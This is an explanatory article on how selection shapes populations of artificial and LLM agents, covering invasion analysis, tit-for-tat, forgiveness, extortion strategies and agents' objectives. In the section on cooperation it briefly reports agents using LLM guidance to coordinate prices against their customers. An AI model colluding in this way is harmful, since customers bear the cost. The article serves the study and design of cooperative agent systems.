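# Designing populations of artificial agents that stay cooperative under selection

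## Populations of agents and how selection acts on them

An artificial agent is a program or robot that chooses actions and receives payoffs from them. In an LLM agent, a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude) either chooses the actions itself or writes a fixed strategy in advance for the program to follow. A population is a set of agents that interact, and its make-up changes over time because people or programs copy some agents and remove others. Bots that negotiate with each other form a population, as do different users' AI assistants when they share an online service and slow it down for each other.

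A population's behaviour can change even when no agent in it changes. Suppose a firm runs a hundred negotiating agents, and every week it deletes the one that earned least and replaces it with a copy of the one that earned most. If one agent's instructions make it bluff, and bluffing raises earnings, about half of the hundred could be bluffing within a year without any of them having learned to bluff.

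Evolutionary game theory is the mathematics of how selection changes a population. John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced it in the 1970s to explain animal behaviour. *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (Traulsen and Hauert, 2008) explains its central idea, which is to equate the payoff from a game with reproductive success. Individuals in the model don't have to reason about what others will do. Strategies with higher payoffs replace those with lower payoffs, either because the individuals using them have more offspring or because others imitate them. Both processes can be implemented in software.

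### What selection needs, and how software supplies it

*The Units of Selection* (Lewontin, 1970) gives the usual statement of the conditions for selection. Individuals must differ (variation), offspring must resemble their parents (heredity), and the differences must be associated with different rates of survival and reproduction (differential copying). For software, the last condition means that people or programs copy some versions more than others.

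Lewontin did not specify a mechanism of inheritance and expressly allowed for a cultural one. Selection also does not require scarcity. Two strains of bacteria in more broth than they can use still undergo selection if one divides faster. This matters for software because copying it takes almost no resources. A version of an agent can become a smaller share of the population without anyone deleting it if users install another version faster.

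A variant is a copyable version of an agent that differs from other versions in strategy, instructions or objective. A variant's fitness is whatever determines how often it is copied. Selection is the change in a population that occurs because some heritable variants leave more copies than others. A variant invades when it starts out rare in a population of another type and spreads. Designers worry about selfish variants, which raise their own payoff at the expense of their group, and aggressive variants, which someone has built or instructed to exploit or attack others.

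Lewontin's conditions are a good working test, but they have exceptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* entry gives counterexamples to both their necessity and their sufficiency. A variant that leaves no more offspring than its rivals, but leaves them in half the time, will spread. A population at a stable mixture of types can meet all the conditions without changing. The entry also describes a subtler problem, taken from the philosopher Okasha, in which the parents with the most offspring are the ones whose offspring resemble them least. An operator who copies the prompts with the highest payoffs, but rewrites them far more heavily than the rest, could meet every condition and see no response to selection. The entry also reports a complaint that Lewontin's conditions don't specify the boundary of the population. This matters to designers because a firm that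 counts only its own agents will miss the selection that happens when customers choose between its agents and a competitor's.

The most direct way to meet the conditions in software is to copy prompts. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) did this deliberately in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*. Each population held 20 agents, all running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and answering the same arithmetic problem in each of 25 rounds. The agents differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before any task. An agent whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt and left. The program then picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random, had the model rewrite that agent's prompt "with variation", and started a new agent with the rewritten prompt. The rewriting supplied variation, the inherited text supplied heredity, and bankruptcy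 and the choice of parents meant that some prompts were copied more than others.

Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a control that kept the rewriting and inheritance but removed two random agents each round and chose parents at random. Average accuracy still rose from 38% to 67%. The rise was not statistically significant across ten runs, but they could not rule out a mutation bias, a change caused by how copies are altered that would occur without selection. Chance also ended many family lines. By the last round, an average of 6.7 of the 20 founders still had descendants in the control, compared with 1.3 in a market that charged agents for every token (a word or piece of a word) they produced. Without a control like this, researchers can't tell whether selection caused a shift in behaviour in a population of prompts.

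Retraining existing models is a second route, and it already operates at scale. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) maps 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a public site where developers post models and adapt each other's. The adaptations form family trees. One tree starts from IBM's granite-3.1 model and contains 146 derivatives across five generations. IBM's model has eighteen direct descendants, but only two of them have descendants of their own. Models from the same family resemble each other more than random pairs do, so there is heredity. They also vary widely, and the variation has a direction. Two models retrained from the same parent are on average more alike than parent and child, which suggests that developers keep making the same kinds of change.

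Laufer and colleagues, though, compared the models' metadata and documentation (licences, languages, tasks), not how the models behave towards other agents. A large family may owe its size to its founder's fame rather than to any trait it passes on. The study therefore shows variation, heredity and very unequal copying together, but not selection for or against cooperation.

In the third route, users switch products, and no files need to be copied. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulates 512 users who each run an assistant. A user can tell a peer which model they use, what general attitude they asked it to take and roughly how satisfied they are. The peer may then adopt the same set-up, so the model and instruction spread as a pair. The simulation leaves out brand loyalty and the cost of switching, both of which would make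 real users slower to change.

These routes differ in how much control humans have over selection. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI*, distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the fitness criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from the environment. The arithmetic market is a breeder scenario, while users switching assistants is much closer to an ecosystem. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the distinction useful but object that regulators can't act on it until someone turns it into measurable thresholds. The distinction is also a matter of degree, since a company may breed its agents and then release them to customers who select among them by quite different criteria.

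### Two games in which defecting pays

An agent cooperates when it gives up something to benefit others, and defects when it withholds that help and keeps the gain for itself. A social dilemma is a situation where each agent gains by defecting, but all do better if all cooperate than if all defect.

The smallest social dilemma is the prisoner's dilemma, which has two players. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, used the standard payoffs, shown here for the player choosing the row:

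| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| Defect | T = 5 | P = 1 |

The letters stand for the reward for mutual cooperation, the temptation to defect, the punishment for mutual defection and the "sucker's payoff". If the other player cooperates, defecting brings 5 instead of 3. If the other defects, defecting brings 1 instead of 0. Defecting is therefore better whatever the other does, and two players who both see this end up with 1 each when they could have had 3. (When the same two players meet again and again, retaliation becomes possible and the reasoning changes.)

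The public goods game extends the problem to groups of any size. In the version that Willis and colleagues used in 2026, each of n players either contributes one unit to a common pot or keeps it. The pot grows by a factor k, and everyone receives an equal share whether or not they contributed:

payoff = k × (number of cooperators) ÷ n, plus 1 if the player defects

In this game, each of n players either keeps one unit or contributes it to a pot, which is multiplied by k and shared equally. With k = 2, each player earns 2 if everyone cooperates and 1 if everyone defects. A player who switches from cooperating to defecting keeps a unit worth 1 but loses k/n from their share of the pot, so they gain 1 − k/n. That gain is 0.5 in a group of 4 and 0.97 in a group of 64, because in the larger group the other players bear almost all of the loss from the missing contribution.

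Within any one group, a defector always earns exactly 1 more than a cooperator, however large the group. The average gap between the two types across a whole population is smaller, 1 − k/n, when groups form at random. This is because every cooperator has at least one cooperator in its group, itself, which raises its average payoff more in a small group. Selection in such a population acts on average payoffs, so group size determines how strongly it favours defection.

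The simulated users fit this pattern. Willis and colleagues had LLMs write strategies under either a "Collective" or a "Selfish" instruction and let the users imitate each other for 2,000 generations. When the assistants played the public goods game in groups of 4, 40% of users ended with the Collective instruction, and welfare was 65% on a scale from universal defection (0%) to universal cooperation (100%). In groups of 64, the figures were 11% and 4%. Incentives can't fully explain the difference, because defecting also pays in groups of 4. Each game ran for 20 rounds, so strategies could respond to the group's earlier behavior. The researchers think that small groups of only Collective agents sometimes did well enough for others to copy them.

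### Three rules for who gets copied

How a population changes depends on both the agents' payoffs and the rule for copying agents based on those payoffs. Three such rules recur in the research.

Replicator dynamics is the simplest. A variant's share of the population grows when its payoff exceeds the population average and shrinks when it falls short. Traulsen and Hauert give the continuous form, in which x is the variant's share, π its payoff and π̄ the average payoff:

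rate of change of x = x × (π − π̄)

For populations that change in discrete generations, the matching step is:

new share = old share × π ÷ π̄

In a large population of 99% cooperators and 1% defectors, agents play the one-shot prisoner's dilemma in random pairs. A defector meets a cooperator 99% of the time and earns 0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 1 = 4.96 on average. A cooperator earns 0.99 × 3 + 0.01 × 0 = 2.97. The population average is 2.99, so after one step of selection the defectors' share is 1% × 4.96 ÷ 2.99, or about 1.7%.

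The defectors' advantage compounds, although it looks harmless at first. Under the same formula, defectors pass half the population at the ninth step and reach 97% at the twelfth. By then the average payoff has fallen from 2.99 to about 1.09, and defectors earn about 1.12, much less than the cooperators earned at the start. Nothing in the rule prevents this decline, because a variant only has to do better than its neighbours at each step, and it can do that even while everyone's payoff, including its own, is falling.

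Replicator dynamics assumes a population large enough for chance effects to average out. The Moran process, which comes from population genetics, uses a fixed number of agents, and chance can affect the outcome. In the 2025 study, Willis and colleagues ran it as a loop. Every agent plays every other, and its total payoff is its fitness. The program clones one agent, chosen with probability proportional to fitness, and the clone replaces an agent chosen uniformly at random. The loop stops when all agents are of one type. With one aggressive, one cooperative and one neutral agent, a single unlucky draw can permanently remove the aggressive type, because the process has no mutation to reintroduce it.

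If j of the N agents are of type A, with fitness f_A, and the rest are of type B, with fitness f_B, then at each step:

chance that A gains an agent = [j × f_A ÷ (j × f_A + (N − j) × f_B)] × (N − j) ÷ N

The first factor is the chance that the clone is an A, and the second is the chance that it replaces a B. When the two types are equally fit, A is equally likely to gain or lose an agent, and Traulsen and Hauert show that a type that starts with i of the N agents takes over with probability i/N. This is because the whole population will eventually descend from one of the original N agents, and if none has an advantage, each has the same chance of being that ancestor.

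*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports Moran runs with aggressive, cooperative and neutral LLM agents. Each type would be expected to take over in about 33% of runs if its behavior neither helped nor hurt it. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini under the plainest prompt, the aggressive type took over in 2% of 500 runs. These agents played repeated games, so the result does not carry over to single encounters.

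In single encounters, by contrast, a lone defector among 99 cooperators has about a 41% chance of taking over, compared with 1% for a variant with no advantage. These figures come from Traulsen and Hauert's formula, using the prisoner's dilemma payoffs and setting fitness equal to payoff. Otherwise the defector dies out by chance, but three separate arrivals raise the chance of a takeover to about 79%. A lone cooperator among 99 defectors earns nothing, so the process never clones it.

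Payoff-biased imitation is the rule closest to how people pick products. An agent, or its user, looks at one randomly chosen peer and compares payoffs. If the agent earns π_i and the peer earns π_j, the agent copies the peer with probability:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β(π_j − π_i)))

Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2006), in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*, adopted this formula from physics, where it is called the Fermi function. β sets how strongly payoffs influence copying. At β = 0 the agent has a 50% chance of copying a peer regardless of payoffs, and at very high β it always copies a peer with a higher payoff and never one with a lower payoff. With β = 1 and the payoffs from the 1% example, a cooperator who looks at a defector has an 88% chance of switching, and a defector who looks at a cooperator has a 12% chance.

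The scale of the payoffs matters as much as β does. The 2026 simulation of 512 users also had β = 1, but Willis and colleagues first rescaled all payoffs to between 0 and 1, so even the largest payoff gap gave a switching probability of only 73%. They report that their results are sensitive to the strength of selection, although larger groups did worse at every setting they tried.

The three rules are more closely related than they look. As a population grows, chance matters less in the Moran process and in imitation, and both approach a deterministic equation of the replicator kind. Traulsen and Hauert illustrate this with a type that is always the better choice and starts at 20% of the population. Repeated runs soon scatter widely in populations of 100, but the scatter is barely visible in populations of 10,000. Chance therefore matters for a firm with a few dozen agents, and a single run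 is weak evidence of how its population will usually evolve.

### Objectives, fitness, and cooperation with whom

An agent's objective, which is what someone has told or trained it to pursue, may not match its fitness, which is what gets it copied. In the arithmetic market, the agents never learned the payment rule and received no feedback, so they couldn't have been pursuing profit, yet profit determined which prompts survived. When the market charged for tokens, the population drifted towards short, wrong answers. In the simulation of 512 users, the instruction was "Collective" or "Selfish", but users copied whoever earned more, regardless of the instruction. Selection can therefore work steadily against a population's objectives, even when those objectives are admirable.

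The word "cooperative" needs similar care, because cooperation that benefits one group can harm another. In the prisoner's dilemma, the two prisoners cooperate by keeping silent, which hinders the police. Among software agents, Pilgrim and colleagues point to work by Tian in which two agents in a market used strategic guidance from an LLM to coordinate their prices. The agents cooperated with each other, but their customers would have preferred them to defect. A claim that a population is cooperative means little unless it specifies who benefits: the agents themselves, their users, the firm that runs them or the public.

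To keep a population cooperative towards a chosen group, a designer first works out which variants could invade the population. The designer then sets the agents' objectives and the copying rule, including whether to copy successful individuals or successful groups. Once the agents are in use, customers and markets also select among them, and this selection may oppose the designer's. The designer must then decide how much the agents may do unsupervised (above all, whether they may copy themselves), which agents meet, and what they can tell each other. The designer can then add reputation systems, mediators, contracts, fines, subsidies, and agents that cooperate unconditionally. Finally, the designer releases aggressive variants into the population to see whether they spread.

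## Working out which variants can invade

Before building any agents, a designer can work out on paper which variants could invade. The designer needs the payoffs of the game, the strategy they hope most agents will use (the residents' strategy), and a list of rare variants that might do better. While a variant is rare, both it and the residents meet almost only residents. The variant can therefore spread if it earns more against a resident than a resident earns against another resident.

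In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, a defector can always spread among cooperators, because it scores 5 against a cooperator, while cooperators score only 3 with each other. Repetition can prevent this, because each agent can base its next move on the other's earlier moves. Biologists call cooperation sustained in this way direct reciprocity.

### Tit-for-tat and its two thresholds

Tit-for-tat, the best-known reciprocal strategy, cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Let w be the probability that a pair plays another round after the current one, so that a match lasts 1/(1 − w) rounds on average. Two tit-for-tat players cooperate throughout, and each can expect a total of

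R + wR + w²R + … = R/(1 − w)

An agent that always defects earns T from tit-for-tat once and P in every later round, which comes to T + wP/(1 − w). It gains nothing by this if

w ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2

A less obvious variant defects, cooperates, defects again and so on. Tit-for-tat is always one step behind it, so the variant collects T, S, T, S, for a total of (T + wS)/(1 − w²). Tit-for-tat resists this one if

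w ≥ (T − R)/(R − S) = (5 − 3)/(3 − 0) = 2/3

The alternating variant is thus the harder one to keep out. At w = 0.6, tit-for-tat holds off unconditional defectors but loses to alternators.

These two checks cover every possible variant. Tit-for-tat's next move depends only on its opponent's last one, so the opponent faces only two situations, one where tit-for-tat is about to cooperate and one where it is about to defect. A best plan needs one move for each situation, and every such plan amounts to always cooperating, always defecting or alternating. *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (García and van Veelen, 2018) gives an algorithm that checks every possible variant against any strategy with a finite set of states. It repeatedly calculates the most that any opponent could earn from each state until the values settle. If the best opponent earns more than the strategy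 earns against itself, that opponent can invade.

The thresholds assume that a defector can't leave its partner. If an agent can defect once and move on to a new partner who knows nothing about it, it earns 5 every time, and a high w for everyone else doesn't help. *Game theory in biology* (Leimar and McNamara, 2023) reviews such models, in which better detection of cheats or a penalty for switching partners limits the damage.

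### Getting started among defectors

Resisting invasion is only half of the problem, since a population may start out full of defectors. At w = 0.9, where a match lasts ten rounds on average, the expected totals for the player in each row are:

| | Against tit-for-tat | Against a defector |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 30 | 9 |
| Always defect | 14 | 10 |

Each strategy does best against itself, so whichever is established tends to stay. A single tit-for-tat player among defectors earns 9 per match while they earn 10. If a share p of a large population plays tit-for-tat and agents meet at random, reciprocators do better when

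30p + 9(1 − p) > 14p + 10(1 − p)

which simplifies to p > 1/17, or about 6%. In a population of exactly 100 the number is eight rather than six, because a reciprocator can't meet itself and so has slightly fewer reciprocators to meet. A small cluster can manage with less. If its members have more than 1/21 of their matches with each other and the rest with defectors, they earn more than defectors who meet only defectors.

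Robert Axelrod, a political scientist, and William Hamilton, an evolutionary biologist, made this into a general argument in 1981. They argued that reciprocity could get started through clusters or kinship, do well against a wide variety of other strategies, and resist invasion once it was common. Their evidence for the second claim came from two computer tournaments Axelrod had run.

### Axelrod's tournaments

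For the first tournament, Axelrod invited academics who had written about the prisoner's dilemma to submit programs. Each of the fourteen programs played 200 rounds against every other program, a copy of itself and a program that moved at random. The payoffs in each round were 5, 3, 1 and 0, and the highest total won. Tit-for-tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport, was the simplest entry and came first. It averaged 504 points a match, compared with the 600 that unbroken mutual cooperation would have earned. Axelrod classed eight programs as "nice" because they were never the first to defect, except perhaps in the last few rounds. These programs took the top eight places.

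Axelrod published the results and opened a second tournament to the public, with 63 programs. Players could not foresee when a game would end, because each move had a 0.00346 chance of being the last. This puts w above 0.996, well past both thresholds. Tit-for-tat won again, and Axelrod credited its success to being nice, quick to retaliate, forgiving and easy to read. He also ran a version in which each program's share of the population rose or fell with its score, and a handful of nice programs came to dominate.

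Critics have since asked how much of this depended on the set-up. In *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015) reanalysed the scores from the first tournament (Amnon Rapoport is not the Rapoport who submitted tit-for-tat). They split the 15 programs into three groups of five in every possible way, and sent each group's winner to a final. Tit-for-tat won 11% of these contests, well behind two other nice programs with 30% and 25%. Each of those two scored 600 to tit-for-tat's 595 when they played it. A program gets this result if it cooperates for 198 rounds and defects in the last two, which was possible because everyone knew the length of the match. The second tournament removed that opportunity.

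Rapoport and colleagues also point out that tit-for-tat never outscored an opponent in a single match, and would have come last if programs had been ranked by matches won. This matters little for a large population under selection, where an agent's total payoff determines how often it is copied. They also note that the order of the eight nice programs depended largely on how each did against two low-scoring "kingmakers", which matters more because low scorers tend to disappear under selection.

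*Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (Knight, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) reports 25,000 repeats of the contest, run with the surviving original code. Tit-for-tat won 63% of the repeats. A program by Otto Borufsen, which came third in the original, won 31%, so Axelrod could easily have announced a different winner. The field was also unusually cooperative, with an average cooperation rate of 75%. Entrants had read about the first tournament, and many wrote programs that would cooperate well with tit-for-tat.

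Borufsen's program came only 16th in a much wider field of 272 strategies, though it was the best of the original entries. Most of the top places went to strategies that researchers had trained by computer search. These strategies cooperated with each other and exploited weaker programs. Tit-for-tat never won in 50,000 repeats of a 176-strategy tournament that Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017) report in *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*.

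The biological side of the 1981 argument has also held up poorly. Leimar and McNamara note that Axelrod and Hamilton mentioned a wide range of species without offering specific evidence for any of them, and that a later review found little firm evidence of reciprocity in animals. They doubt that animals' interactions look much like a repeated prisoner's dilemma. This objection matters less for software, because a designer can arrange for agents to recognise each other and meet again. The tournaments are better evidence that reciprocity can do well than that any one program is the best choice, because a program's rank depends on which other programs enter.

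### Mistakes and how much to forgive

Suppose two tit-for-tat players are cooperating and one defects by accident, perhaps because a message got lost. The other retaliates in the next round, the first retaliates in the round after that, and so on. Each player now alternates between earning 5 and 0, which averages 2.5 per round instead of the 3 they earned by cooperating. Further mistakes can restore cooperation or lead to mutual defection. Over a long enough match, they spend a quarter of their time in each of the four possible outcomes and average 2.25, the same as two players who choose each move by tossing a coin.

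How much errors matter depends on the length of the match. If each move has a 1% chance of going wrong, 83% of matches at w = 0.9 end without a mistake, but only 2% of 200-round matches do. Longer matches make defection easier to deter, but they also leave more rounds in which errors can do harm. When Knight and colleagues added a 1% error rate to the second tournament, average cooperation fell from 75% to 65%. Borufsen's program, which has a routine for ending alternating retaliation, finished ahead of tit-for-tat.

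One remedy is generosity. Generous tit-for-tat cooperates after a defection with some probability q, and otherwise retaliates. Too much generosity invites exploitation, and the limit is easy to work out. An agent that defects once and then cooperates gains T − R = 2 immediately. In the next round, if there is one, it loses R − S = 3 unless its partner lets the defection pass. Defecting therefore doesn't pay as long as

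3w(1 − q) ≥ 2, or q ≤ 1 − 2/(3w)

At w = 0.9, a population can safely overlook about a quarter of defections (q = 0.26), and in very long matches a third. With q = 1/4, a feud ends after three retaliations on average. When Knight and colleagues added about 19 later strategies from another well-known contest to Axelrod's field, a version with q = 1/3 came third, one place ahead of tit-for-tat.

Another remedy is win-stay, lose-shift, which repeats its last move after earning 5 or 3 and switches after earning 1 or 0. If one of two such players defects by mistake, both defect in the next round and then return to cooperation. Nowak and Sigmund (1993), in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat*, found that it did unexpectedly well in simulated populations with mutation and selection. But it fails the invasion test against an unconditional defector. It switches every round,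 so the defector earns 5, 1, 5, 1 and so on. This averages 3, the same as mutual cooperation, and because the 5 comes first, the defector's expected total is higher at every w below 1. If T were 4 instead of 5, win-stay, lose-shift would resist the defector from w = 1/2 upwards. A small change in payoffs can decide which strategy is safe, so designers should redo the calculation with their own numbers.

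### Why no strategy is permanently safe

Tit-for-tat has a second weakness. In a population without defectors or errors, an agent that always cooperates earns exactly what tit-for-tat earns, so selection favors neither and the share of unconditional cooperators drifts up or down by chance. At w = 0.9, a defector earns 50 from an unconditional cooperator and 14 from tit-for-tat, while everyone else earns 30. Once unconditional cooperators exceed 4/9 of the population, or about 44%, a rare defector can invade. García and van Veelen call this an indirect invasion, because the spread of a harmless variant allows a harmful one to invade.

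Whether tit-for-tat counts as stable therefore depends on the definition. Axelrod required only that no variant earn more against the residents than they earn against each other, and tit-for-tat meets this condition if w is high enough. Maynard Smith and Price's definition of an evolutionarily stable strategy adds that if a variant earns the same against the residents as they earn against each other, the residents must earn more against the variant than it earns against itself. Leimar and McNamara explain that tit-for-tat fails this second condition because unconditional cooperators tie with it in both comparisons.

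Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987), in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game*, proved that this problem affects every pure strategy, meaning one that never randomises. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Stability Concepts in Evolutionary Games* describes their condition, a variant that ties with the residents must also do no better against any third strategy than the residents do. Some variant always breaks this condition, because for any resident strategy there are others that behave identically towards it and differ only in situations that never arise among residents. A third strategy can create such a situation and reward the different response.

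Tit-for-two-tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, can spread and displace tit-for-tat if the population also includes a few agents that play tit-for-tat but open with a defection. Tit-for-tat and tit-for-two-tats always cooperate with each other, but they earn different payoffs against these agents. At w = 0.9, tit-for-tat earns 23.7 because it and its opponent take turns retaliating, while tit-for-two-tats ignores the opening defection and earns 27. The population remains cooperative as tit-for-two-tats spreads, but it becomes vulnerable to alternators, which earn 40.5 against tit-for-two-tats.

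The proof assumes that players make no mistakes, that matches are likely enough to continue, and that mutation can supply any strategy, including several at once. Later work extended the result beyond pure strategies, but the assumption about mistakes matters. *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* (Boyd, 1989) showed that a pure strategy can be evolutionarily stable if every move carries some chance of error. Errors make every situation come up occasionally, so variants that would tie without errors no longer do. The strategy must then be the best reply to itself after every possible history of play. One much-discussed candidate is contrite tit-for-tat, which does not retaliate when punished for its own mistakes.

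This is only partly reassuring, because errors can also stabilise unconditional defection. Among unconditional defectors, an agent loses by cooperating, whatever happened in earlier rounds. The order of moves also matters. *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints* (2022) finds that when errors occur and players take turns, as negotiating agents often do, no cooperative strategy that remembers only one round is evolutionarily stable.

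García and van Veelen simulated error-free play with an unlimited set of strategies. Populations of 512 and 1,024 started with unconditional defectors, and mutation could add, delete or rewire the states of any program. Cooperation rose and collapsed repeatedly. In related work with the same method, they attributed more than 80% of the transitions in populations above 500 to indirect invasions. Indirect invasions can also lead from defection to cooperation. Agents that defect first and then copy their partner can drift into a population of defectors, and agents that open with two cooperative moves can then invade by cooperating with these copiers.

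García and van Veelen conclude that cleverer strategies won't stop these cycles, and that how new variants arise has more influence on the level of cooperation. A designer who controls how agents are rewritten may therefore do better to block the stepping stones than to search for an unbeatable strategy. Unconditional cooperators are one stepping stone, and keeping them below 4/9 of the population is not enough, because that threshold applies only to invasion by agents that always defect. At w = 0.9, an alternator can invade once unconditional cooperators exceed 7/27 of the population (about 26%). The threshold is 1/27 (about 4%) for an agent that defects once as a test and then exploits only the partners that didn't retaliate.

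### Extortion

In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson described a class of strategies that looked like a serious threat to cooperative populations. A zero-determinant strategy sets its probability of cooperating after each outcome so that the two players' long-run average payoffs obey a fixed linear relation, whatever the opponent does. An extortionate one enforces

own average − P = χ × (opponent's average − P)

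with χ greater than 1. With the usual payoffs and χ = 3, one such strategy cooperates with probability 11/13 after mutual cooperation, 1/2 after being exploited, 7/26 after exploiting its opponent, and 0 after mutual defection. Against an unconditional cooperator it averages 3.73 and leaves the cooperator 1.91. The victim can't improve on this by retaliating, because any loss it inflicts also lowers its own payoff.

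Extortioners do badly against each other. Each enforces a surplus over P three times as large as the other's, which is possible only if both surpluses are zero. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012) point out in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* that a successful strategy spreads and so meets more copies of itself, and that two extortioners earn no more than P, here 1, from each other. An extortioner also earns only 1 against tit-for-tat, which ends up with the same average payoff as its opponent. Tit-for-tat players earn 3 from each other, so extortioners can't invade them, as *Evolutionary Extortion and Mischief* (2013) also concludes.

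Unconditional cooperators are easier to invade. The χ = 3 extortioner scores 3.73 against them, while they score 3 against each other, so it can spread. Its advantage shrinks as it becomes common, and in a population of just these two types it stops spreading when it reaches 4/9 of the population. Both types then average about 2.5, less than the 3 that cooperators earned before the invasion.

Some exceptions resemble commercial uses of agents. Hilbe and colleagues find that extortion has much better prospects when the two players come from separate populations, because extortioners then never play each other. This would be the case if a firm's sales agents dealt with its customers' purchasing agents. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (Adami and Hintze, 2012) shows that zero-determinant players can be stable if they recognise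 each other and can still exploit everyone else.

Population size also affects which variants can invade. Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, the evolution of zero-determinant strategies*, find that extortion succeeds only in very small populations. With two agents, for instance, an agent only has to earn more than the other. In larger populations the successful zero-determinant strategies are generous ones, which reward cooperation and accept a smaller share when it breaks down. Other strategies can replace the most robust of these only by drift, but this still leaves a risk of slow, indirect invasion.

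### The resulting list

For the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, the analysis gives a designer these variants to watch for:

| Rare variant | Residents | Condition for it to spread |
|---|---|---|
| Always defects | Tit-for-tat | w below 1/2 |
| Alternates between defecting and cooperating | Tit-for-tat | w below 2/3 |
| Alternates between defecting and cooperating | Generous tit-for-tat | q above 1 − 2/(3w) |
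| Alternates between defecting and cooperating | Tit-for-two-tats | Any w |
| Always defects | Win-stay, lose-shift | Any w below 1 |
| Always defects | Tit-for-tat mixed with unconditional cooperators | More than 4/9 cooperate unconditionally (at w = 0.9) |
| Defects once, then exploits partners that didn't retaliate | Tit-for-tat mixed with unconditional cooperators | More than 1/27 cooperate unconditionally (at w = 0.9) |
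| Defects only in the last round | Tit-for-tat | Agents know which round is the last |
| Defects, then changes partner | Tit-for-tat | Switching is cheap and new partners don't know its record |
| Extorts | Unconditional cooperators | Long matches; it stalls at 4/9 if χ = 3, unless it can avoid or recognise its copies |

A designer can change most of the conditions, such as how often partners meet again or whether they can tell when their interaction will end. If partners rarely meet twice, w is too low for any of these reciprocal strategies, and the designer needs another mechanism, such as reputation. The list also includes only variants that somebody thought of, which is one reason to run simulated invasions with LLM agents as well.

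## Setting the objective each agent pursues

The agents analysed so far followed fixed strategies, but many artificial agents choose their moves to pursue an objective. The default objective is the agent's own payoff. A designer who wants cooperation can have the agent maximise the group's total payoff or a weighted mix of its own payoff and its partner's, or can add a penalty for unequal outcomes. The designer can also leave the objective open and let selection shape it.

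Whichever objective the designer chooses must also survive the copying rule, which may reward something else.

### Weighing the partner's payoff

The simplest mixed objective is

own payoff + α × partner's payoff

At α = 0 the agent is selfish. At α = 1 it gives both payoffs equal weight and so maximises the pair's total. In *Social Preferences and Cooperation*, Hashidate (2026) uses this formula to analyse the one-shot prisoner's dilemma. The thresholds below use the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

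Suppose the partner is going to defect. If the agent cooperates, it earns 0 and its partner earns 5, which the agent values at 5α. If it defects, both earn 1, which it values at 1 + α. Cooperating is at least as good when

5α ≥ 1 + α, or α ≥ 1/4

Now suppose the partner is going to cooperate. Cooperating gives both players 3, worth 3 + 3α to the agent, while defecting brings it 5 and its partner nothing. Cooperating is at least as good when

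3 + 3α ≥ 5, or α ≥ 2/3

In general, the thresholds are (P − S)/(T − P) and (T − R)/(R − S). Each is the payoff the agent loses by cooperating divided by the payoff its partner gains. An agent that cooperates with a defector loses 1 and its partner gains 4, whereas an agent that cooperates with a cooperator loses 2 and its partner gains 3.

An agent with α above 2/3 therefore always cooperates, and one with α below 1/4 always defects. Between the thresholds, an agent does best by cooperating with defectors and defecting against cooperators, which is close to the opposite of reciprocity. A designer who sets α to 1/2 hoping for a moderately cooperative agent would get one that behaves this way instead.

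The order of the thresholds depends on the payoffs. If R were above 4 and the other payoffs were unchanged, an agent between the thresholds would cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors, so its best move would depend on what it expected its partner to do. Hashidate shows that in such games, the same payoffs and the same correct beliefs about how altruistic players are can support either full cooperation or full defection.

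### Why copying by payoff removes altruists

When an agent with α = 1 meets one with α = 0, the altruist cooperates and earns 0, while the other defects and earns 5. The altruist chose correctly by its own objective, because a total of 5 is better than the 2 they would have earned by both defecting. But if an operator copies agents according to their own payoffs, the altruist leaves no copies. In a large population, the two types behave like unconditional cooperators and defectors, so the selfish agents take over. Raising α further doesn't help, since the altruist already cooperates every time.

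The altruistic objective can last if the copying rule rewards it. If the operator scores each agent by its pair's combined payoff, each agent scores 6 in a pair of altruists, 5 in a mixed pair and 2 in a selfish pair, so altruists score higher on average whatever the mix. The objective can also last if agents with similar objectives meet each other (biologists measure this similarity as relatedness). If agents meet only their own type, each altruist gets a payoff of 3 and each selfish agent gets 1.

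Another option is to make agents' objectives visible to each other. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (2021) reviews earlier models in which caring about others directly lowers a player's payoff but can raise it indirectly if other players see it and respond favourably. Salahshour and Couzin (2025), in *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas*, simulated this with T = 5, P = 1 and S = 0. Each of 10,000 agents inherited a weight on its partner's payoff and knew its partner's weight. Each pair played a Nash equilibrium, in which neither agent could better meet its own objective by changing only its own move. Copying depended only on the agents' own payoffs.

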